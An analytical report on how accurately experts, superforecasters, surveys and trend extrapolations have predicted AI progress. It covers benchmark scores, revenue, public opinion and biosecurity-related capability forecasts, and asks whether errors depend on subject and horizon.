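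Because benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, the worse of two forecasts can also look better. The FrontierMath record is 94%, so the expert panel's median forecast of 55% for January 2028 is so far 39 points too low, while its forecast of 75% for January 2031 is only 19 points too low. But the 2031 forecast is worse, because the experts allowed three more years for it and AI has already passed it too.

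## Does the direction of error change with the subject or the horizon?

The direction of error depends on the subject. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores and AI companies' revenue, and overestimated public concern. In biology, they made large errors in both directions, depending on what the question measured. Errors also seem to grow with the horizon, but this is harder to establish because the longest-range forecasts are mostly also the oldest.

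### Biology: test scores and practical help

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, how thirteen possible AI capabilities would change it, and when AI would reach them. One capability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

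Part of this error may have come from misjudging virologists rather than AI. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers ran the comparison with virologists only after collecting the forecasts, so participants had to guess how well virologists would do as well as how fast AI would improve. The test is hard for people too. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%.

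The early arrival of one capability is also weaker evidence than it looks, because thirteen could have arrived early. If each had an independent 5% chance of arriving so soon, the chance of at least one early arrival would be 49%. The Institute thinks AI has probably reached a second capability, answering long written questions about biological threats. On the same assumptions, the chance of two or more early arrivals would be 14%.

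Good test scores don't guarantee practical help. In mid-2025 the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a set of laboratory tasks. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of each group that would complete the three core tasks. The median forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without. The trial's own paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), reports that 4 of 77 people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%).

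The 27% forecast for the AI group was clearly too high, since it would have meant about 21 successes instead of four. It is less clear that forecasters were wrong about the difference AI makes. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is within the trial's 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a doubling. Forecasters also overestimated the group without AI, so some of their error came from underestimating how hard laboratory work is for beginners.

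The superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial, with a median of 16% for the AI group, and the virologists were furthest off, at 40%. The superforecasters had done worse than the experts on the 2022 tournament's AI benchmarks. They expected less of AI in both cases, which made them more accurate on the trial but less accurate on the benchmarks.

Epoch AI links the 2025 survey's low forecast for OpenAI's biological risk rating to a study in which biology experts and superforecasters drastically underestimated how much AI helps people. That appears to be the Institute's study, but its participants were surprised by a test score. The trial measured practical help directly, and its forecasters overestimated that help. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't settle how much later models such as GPT-5.2 can help.

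### The errors by subject

The table lists these two results alongside those for other subjects, including results from Epoch AI on the 2025 survey and from the Forecasting Research Institute on the 2022 tournament. For the tournament's AI outcomes, the table shows the probability that experts assigned to a result at least as good as the actual one.

| Subject | Study | Horizon | Direction and rough size of error |
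|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Hypermind contest (MATH) | 10 months | Pessimistic, 38 points |
| Mathematics | 2022 tournament (MATH, Olympiad gold) | 2–3 years | Pessimistic, experts gave 21% and 9% |
| Mathematics | 2025 survey (FrontierMath) | 1 year | Almost none |
| Mathematics | Expert panel (FrontierMath) | Half a year | Pessimistic, 10 points |
| Coding | 2025 survey (SWE-bench Verified) | 1 year | Optimistic, 7 points |
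| Coding | 2025 survey (RE-Bench) | 1 year | Almost none |
| Coding | Expert panel (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 1 year | Pessimistic, at least 19 points |
| Language understanding | Hypermind contest (MMLU) | 10 months | Pessimistic, 10 points |
| Language understanding | 2022 tournament (MMLU, QuALITY) | 2 years | Pessimistic, experts gave 25% and 44% |
| Computer use | 2025 survey (OSWorld) | 1 year | Pessimistic, 13 points |
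| Cybersecurity | 2025 survey (Cybench) | 1 year | Pessimistic, 20 points |
| Biology | Biosecurity study (virology test) | Over 5 years | Pessimistic, about 5 years or more |
| Biology | Laboratory trial | Under 3 months | Optimistic, 22 points |
| Computing power and cost | Metaculus tournament (largest training run) | Up to 2 years | Optimistic, a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Computing power and cost | 2022 tournament (cost of largest experiment) | 2 years | Pessimistic for superforecasters, a factor of at least 1.7 |
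| Revenue | 2025 survey | 1 year | Pessimistic, a factor of 1.9 |
| Adoption | Expert panel (AI-assisted work hours) | Half a year | Pessimistic, 1.7 points |
| Public opinion | 2025 survey | 1 year | Optimistic, a factor of 3 |

Computer use, adoption, revenue and public opinion have only one question each here. Cybersecurity also has one, apart from the question about OpenAI's risk rating. Biology has two, with errors in opposite directions. Only mathematics, coding and language understanding have several, and most of those are about a handful of benchmarks.

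Comparing questions that the same people answered at the same time is a better test of whether the subject matters, because the forecasters, the date and the horizon stay roughly fixed. Three studies allow this comparison, and in each, the errors went both ways, which a general tendency to expect too much or too little can't explain. In the 2025 survey, respondents expected too little revenue and too much public concern. In the 2022 tournament, participants underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. In the Metaculus tournament, Prieto found that forecasts were too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about papers and computing power.

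Revenue and adoption don't fit the view that people underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects on the world. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this view, that models have become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded even the forecast in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, whose predictions were mostly too fast. The evidence from adoption is weaker because the forecast started from a figure that researchers later doubled.

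Epoch AI's more modest explanation is that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects than for benchmarks. That would make the errors larger without pushing them in one direction. This fits the survey fairly well, since the revenue and public concern forecasts were off by factors of about two and three, in opposite directions.

The direction of error for computing power may have changed over time. Metaculus forecasters overestimated how fast the largest training run would grow up to early 2023, while the 2022 tournament's superforecasters seem to have underestimated growth in spending, which had been flat for several years. Their forecasts covered different quantities (computation and dollars, respectively), but both groups may have relied too much on the recent past.

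### Subject and horizon in prediction markets

The effect of the horizon may differ between subjects. The best data on this come from Le's study of Kalshi and Polymarket, which sorts Kalshi contracts into six subjects and nine bands of time before resolution, but none of the subjects is technology. Technology launches on Polymarket fall into an "Other" group with celebrity events and internet jokes. Le leaves this group, which makes up 42.5% of Polymarket's contracts, out of the comparison by subject.

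The table gives some of the calibration slopes. A slope above 1 means prices were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

| Subject | Last hour | 2 days to 1 week | More than a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
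| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

If prices in a category are not systematically too high or too low, a sports contract priced at 70 cents with more than a month to go has about an 81% chance of paying out, while an entertainment contract at the same price has about a 69% chance. Weather prices are too cautious a month ahead and too extreme in the last hour, perhaps because traders overreact to the latest forecast.

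Le also finds that horizon alone accounts for 30% of the variation in slopes, subject for another 15%, and particular combinations of the two for a further 26%. These shares fall to 19%, 8% and 11% in a model that allows for noise in the estimates, but the combinations still matter. A horizon effect in AI benchmark forecasts might therefore not hold for forecasts of AI revenue or adoption. The slopes measure only whether prices are too cautious or too extreme, not whether traders expect too much or too little of AI.

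### Why errors grow with the horizon

A forecaster who assumes too low a growth rate makes a bigger error the further ahead she looks, even though she has made only one mistake. If growth is steady, her forecast falls short by this factor after t years:

Shortfall = (actual yearly growth / assumed yearly growth)^t

Many respondents to the 2025 survey expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.75-fold. A forecast of threefold annual growth would therefore be too low by a factor of 1.6 (4.75/3) after one year. If both rates continued, it would be too low by a factor of 2.5 after two years and 4.0 after three.

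Revenue since then has roughly followed this pattern. A forecast that revenue would triple every year from $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 would have given about $40 billion by August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by then, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of 2.6 after 20 months. This error is slightly larger than the formula gives because growth sped up.

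The same mistake looks smaller when measured in time. A level of revenue that the forecaster expects in one year arrives after about eight and a half months, and one she expects in three years arrives after about 25 months, so both arrive about 30% early.

Whether the outcome moves further into the tail of a forecast at longer horizons depends on how the forecaster treats uncertainty from year to year. Suppose her 80% range for annual revenue growth is 2-fold to 5-fold. If she assumes that the same unknown rate will hold in both years, her two-year range is 4-fold to 25-fold. Actual growth of 4.75-fold a year, or 22.6-fold over two years, then falls inside both ranges, at the same percentile of each forecast. But if she treats each year's growth as independent, she expects high and low years to partly cancel, and her two-year range is too narrow. The outcome then moves further into the tail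 with each year that growth continues at that rate.

On FrontierMath, the expert panel also expected progress to slow. The panellists' medians for January 2026, 2028 and 2031 imply gains of about 24 points a year at first, then 12, then 7. Instead, the score rose by about 22 points in the first half-year and by another 53 by September 2026. Forecasters who expect a slowdown risk especially large errors at long horizons, though they will be right about any benchmark that is close to its ceiling.

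### Half a year, one year and three years ahead

Longer-range forecasts had larger errors on several benchmarks, but outcomes fell at similar percentiles of the experts' forecasts whether the horizon was short or long. Two of the expert panel's half-year forecasts have come due, with outcomes at about the 74th and 71st percentiles. In the 2022 tournament, which looked two to three years ahead, the four AI outcomes averaged about the 75th percentile of the experts' forecasts. Experts therefore tended to underestimate progress by a similar amount at both horizons, though this is based on only six outcomes. The tournament's superforecasters were further off, with outcomes averaging near the 90th percentile of their forecasts.

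The errors in one-year forecasts varied in size and direction. The 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts were only slightly too low overall, and Jacob Steinhardt's two forecasts for June 2023 were slightly off in opposite directions. The Hypermind contest's forecasts, made slightly less than a year ahead, were far too low for both MATH and MMLU.

The pattern reverses for the longest and shortest forecasts, so longer forecasts are not always more pessimistic. Alexander judged AI researchers' 2016 forecasts "just right" after six years, and most of the milestones due by then had come late. The forecasters in the laboratory trial looked less than three months ahead and expected far too much.

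The horizon test in Prieto's analysis doesn't help much here, because it was imprecise and measured accuracy rather than direction.

### Horizon or date of forecast?

Horizons are hard to compare across studies because the longer forecasts were generally made earlier. Any four-year forecast that has come due by early December 2026 was made no later than early December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. The tournament's forecasts for 2024 and 2025 date from before the release, while most of the half-year and one-year results in the table come from 2025. If long forecasts look worse, the reason could be their length, or that people in 2022 didn't yet know how well language models would work.

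More data won't completely remove the problem, because a forecast's target date is the date it was made plus the horizon. An analyst who compares one-year and three-year forecasts made on the same day is also comparing progress in different years. If she instead compares forecasts with the same target date, the people who made the later ones had more information. She needs forecasts of the same quantity made every year for one, two and three years ahead.

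Forecasts of the best score on the MATH benchmark cover several horizons. Hypermind's forecasters gave medians of 12.7%, 21% and 31% for June 2022, 2023 and 2024. *AI forecasting two years in* gives 2024 medians of 80.7% for Steinhardt's July 2022 forecast and 88.9% for a Metaculus forecast from August 2023. The best score was 50.3% in June 2022, 69.6% in June 2023 and about 90% in 2024.

| Forecast made | About 1 year ahead | About 2 years ahead | About 3 years ahead |
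|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 (Hypermind) | 38 points too low | 49 too low | 59 too low |
| July 2022 (Steinhardt) | Slightly too high | 9 too low | – |
| August 2023 (Metaculus) | 1 too low | – | – |

In the first two rows, forecasts made on the same date had larger errors at longer horizons, but the date mattered more than the horizon. The one-year error fell from 38 points for the 2021 forecasts to almost nothing for the 2022 forecasts, and the two-year error fell from 49 points to 9. The main reason is probably Google's Minerva, which came out between those two forecast dates. The timing of its announcement inflated the 38-point error, but not the errors at two and three years.

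The rows come from different forecasters, which could also explain some of the improvement. Hypermind's forecasters did improve on MATH, where their August 2022 forecast gave a reasonable chance to the June 2023 result. Their MMLU forecasts didn't improve. They missed by about 10 points in the first year, and their July 2022 median for June 2023 was about 14 points too low.

FrontierMath allows a similar comparison using only forecasts made after ChatGPT's release. The panel's half-year forecast was about 10 points too low. Its forecast for January 2028, made at the same time, was already 39 points too low by September 2026. Errors therefore grew with the horizon in forecasts made after ChatGPT's release as well as in earlier ones.

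The date of a forecast can also affect the direction of error, even when the horizon barely changes. In AI Digest's 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was too low before OpenAI announced o3 and too high afterwards. Two one-year surveys could therefore err in opposite directions because one closed just before a breakthrough and the other just after.

Questions that people forecast repeatedly should provide better data. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) asked about several dates and stayed open from July 2022 to June 2025. An analyst with the full history of its 60 forecasters' answers could compare the forecasts made for each date at many different times before it. No one seems to have published such an analysis, and one benchmark wouldn't be enough to show whether the direction of error changes with the horizon.

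The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated their survey for 2026, again with a horizon of about a year. Comparing its errors with those for 2025 will help show whether forecasters have learned, though the participants and some of the questions have changed. The expert panel has also started to repeat questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the first is about AI's effect on society by 2040, so its answers can't be scored soon.

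Revenue would be a good quantity to forecast every year at several horizons because, unlike a benchmark score, it has no ceiling to limit the size of the longer-range errors.

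## Would extending the trend have beaten the forecasters?

Forecasters were too pessimistic about benchmarks, but simply extending the trend also tended to give forecasts that were too low. In early 2025, researchers published several forecasts that assumed AI would keep improving at its past rate, and most underestimated its progress.

### Straight lines in log-odds

A straight line through percentage scores eventually passes 100%, so analysts often convert the score p, written as a fraction, into log-odds. This is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

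Log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0. Lower scores have negative log-odds and higher scores have positive log-odds, with no limit in either direction. The table shows the scores that correspond to equal steps in log-odds.

| Log-odds | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% |

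A one-unit increase in the model's ability adds about 3 percentage points at the bottom, 23 in the middle and 3 at the top. At the bottom, nearly every problem is far too hard for the model, so a moderate improvement lets it solve few more. In the middle, many problems are only slightly too hard, and near the top few unsolved problems remain. Someone who watches only the percentages will see slow progress, then fast progress, then slow progress again, even if the model's ability rises steadily.

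Log-odds also make Todd's correction for benchmark gains more precise. He came to see a gain from 2% to 4% as about equal to one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, these gains are 0.71 and 0.81. A gain of 0.71 also raises a score from 60% to 75%.

Progress on FrontierMath was uneven even in log-odds. The successive records of 2%, 24%, 40.7% and 94% have log-odds of −3.9, −1.2, −0.4 and 2.8. The first jump, when OpenAI announced o3, added 2.7 units within weeks. All of 2025 added only 0.8, and the first nine months of 2026 added 3.1.

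The rule is hard to apply because the result depends on which scores the line runs through. A line drawn at the end of 2025 from the 2% record of November 2024 to the latest score would have reached about 87% in September 2026, fairly close to the actual 94%. If the line had started a few weeks later, at o3's 24%, it would have reached only about 54%. A line drawn in December 2024 through the only two records then available would have passed 99% by the spring of 2025.

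### Forecasts published in advance

David Owen's 2024 study for Epoch AI examined how well the computing power used to train language models predicts their scores on BIG-Bench, a collection of hundreds of varied tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises his finding that average performance across tasks was predictable but performance on individual tasks was not. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) cites him on why forecasting is especially hard before scores on a benchmark start to rise steeply. FrontierMath had not yet reached that point when its record was 2%.

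To forecast benchmark scores for January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues first extended a straight line through the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. They then used an S-shaped curve to convert the predicted rating into a benchmark score.

They chose this method after testing six on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and using it to predict the scores of newer ones. Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, and using the ratings as an intermediate step reduced it to 9.5. A method based on a summary of several benchmarks did slightly better, at 8.2, but ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. Some of the tests looked only two months ahead, so they provided little evidence about accuracy over a year.

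Pimpale and colleagues forecast that agents with the best available supporting software would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The actual scores were 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 6 points below the forecast, and 82% on Cybench, 16 points above it. Their RE-Bench forecast of 0.73 was well below the actual score of 1.13. They had expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it about a year earlier.

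The RE-Bench comparison is somewhat unfair to the method. The forecast relied on eight models that METR had tested without trying hard to get their best performance. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for reasoning models.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) reported that the time horizon of AI models at 50% success had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR forecast that if that continued, AI agents would, in under five years, complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on most of 170 tasks, estimated each model's horizon from its successes and failures, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The doubling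 time was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

The deadline for METR's prediction is still years away, but the predicted doubling time can already be checked. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Nine months of growth at the predicted rate would have raised that to about 150 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

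The forecast was too low even after allowing for a later correction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would still leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes.

A forecaster extending the trend had to choose between the long-run trend and a possibly faster recent one. Kwa and colleagues at METR noted that o3 was above the long-run line and that progress since 2024 might be quicker, but they had little confidence in a trend based on seven leading models. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's original report suggested that the recent doubling time might be three to five months. That would have predicted between 3.5 and 8 hours for November 2025, a range that includes the actual 5 hours and 20 minutes.

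### The speed-up in 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in its Capabilities Index, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to the records and tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend between them. The lines fitted best with the bend at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

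The size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, a two-line model scored better than a single line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the more complicated model.

A forecaster who extended the earlier line from April 2024 would have been about 11 points too low by November 2025. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro, the record-holder in November 2025. Even a forecaster with no tendency to underestimate AI would have made this error, because it came from a change that was not yet in the data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes this as a general limit of trend extrapolation, which assumes continuity and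 so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. Three measures showed strong evidence of faster progress: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML, did not, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

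On the three measures where progress sped up, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But the three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies can use those checks in training. Progress may not have sped up as much on other kinds of work.

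Reasoning models may not fully explain the faster growth in time horizons either. According to *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the faster growth seems to have begun in February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. Several models without built-in reasoning also fit the faster trend.

Forecasters would have had trouble spotting the change quickly. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method falsely detected a speed-up 38% of the time. On the real data, it estimated a 1.95-fold speed-up, just below their twofold threshold for detection.

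A line fitted to the whole record is also slow to reflect a change of pace because it still includes the old models. In its January 2026 update, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, the same as before the update, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A forecaster who uses only the latest models will catch a speed-up sooner but will also mistake chance variation for a real change more often.

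The speed-up can excuse only some of the forecasters' errors. Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MATH and MMLU scores for June 2022, almost two years before Epoch AI estimates the speed-up began. Errors in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 2022 forecasts for 2024 and 2025 are more excusable, because no rule applied to the data available in 2022 would have revealed a later speed-up. The expert panel made its first forecasts more than a year after the speed-up began, when some evidence of it was already public.

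### People against trend lines

Several questions allow a direct comparison between people's forecasts and an extended trend. The trend forecasts for the three benchmarks and for AI matching superforecasters were published in advance. The other two trend forecasts are simple calculations from growth rates reported by Epoch AI and METR.

| Question | Trend forecast | People's median forecast | Outcome |
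|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026 | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, start of 2026 | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench, start of 2026 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 30 April 2026 | About 161 | 164 | 159 |
| AI matches superforecasters on ForecastBench | Late 2026 | 2028 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | Probably by July 2026 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.6 or 5.8 hours | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

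On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the trend was slightly closer to the actual results than the respondents to AI Digest's survey were, but it missed in the same direction. On RE-Bench, the respondents were almost exactly right and the trend was far too low. Using the trend would not have removed the lean in the forecasts for these three benchmarks, even though Pimpale and colleagues published it a few weeks after the survey closed.

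Extending the trend was more accurate than the Metaculus crowd on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the crowd overestimated progress. This fits Owen's finding that averages are easier to predict than single tasks. Extending the trend was also more accurate than the panel on ForecastBench, but that comparison is less direct because the panel predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters, while the trend gives a date for when AI would match them.

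The two trend forecasts for the time horizon differ because they use different doubling times. When the panel's survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues estimated that this measure doubles every 204 days, which gives 3.6 hours by the end of the year. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that horizons at 50% and 80% success follow similar trends, so the 131-day doubling time since 2023 is a reasonable alternative. Using it gives 5.8 hours.

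The panel's medians were almost the same as the older trend's forecast, although METR had published the faster estimate in January. By May the record was already 3.1 hours, so the faster trend looks more accurate so far. The experts may have gone wrong on this question by following an outdated trend.

### Should forecasters correct for past errors?

Some forecasters think the record justifies expecting faster progress. Todd says his forecasts improved after he stopped choosing values between the older trend and the faster one. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 is close to the 5.8 hours that the faster trend gives. But few of his later forecasts have resolved.

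Ajeya Cotra also seems to have chosen a middle course between two trends. In January 2026, she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at 50% success by the end of the year. By METR's estimates at the time, extending the trend since 2019 would have given about 20 hours, and extending the trend since 2024 about 62 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative".

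Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress after a striking result, as many did with FrontierMath after o3. Extending a trend can lead to the same mistake. Epoch AI notes that simulations based on the limited data then available also pointed to high scores.

A fast trend can also end. *METR time horizons now 10x year* agrees that growth in time horizons sped up but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses a large share of AI companies' computing budgets. Progress on FrontierMath had not slowed by September 2026, but one benchmark isn't enough to rule out a slowdown.

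One way to test a correction is to estimate it from old errors and apply it to later forecasts. In log-odds, Hypermind's forecasts for June 2022 were too low by 0.47 on MMLU and 1.94 on MATH, an average of 1.20. The table shows the effect of raising AI Digest respondents' median forecasts for 2025 by the smaller error or by the average. It leaves out RE-Bench, whose scores aren't percentages.

| Benchmark | Original forecast | Raised by 0.47 | Raised by 1.20 | Result |
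|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 92% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 72% | 84% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 71% | 83% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 52% | 69% | 40.7% |
| Average error | 10 points | 8.5 points | 14 points | – |

The smaller correction would have helped slightly, while the larger one would have made the forecasts worse. The larger correction is also hard to defend because the timing of Minerva's announcement inflated the 2022 error on MATH. The smaller one would have raised the expert panel's first FrontierMath forecast from 31% to 42%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. But a forecaster in 2025 could not have known which correction to use.

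Any such correction should also be limited to subjects where forecasts have been too low. Forecasts of public concern about AI and of beginners' success in the laboratory with AI's help were already too high, and the correction would have raised them further.
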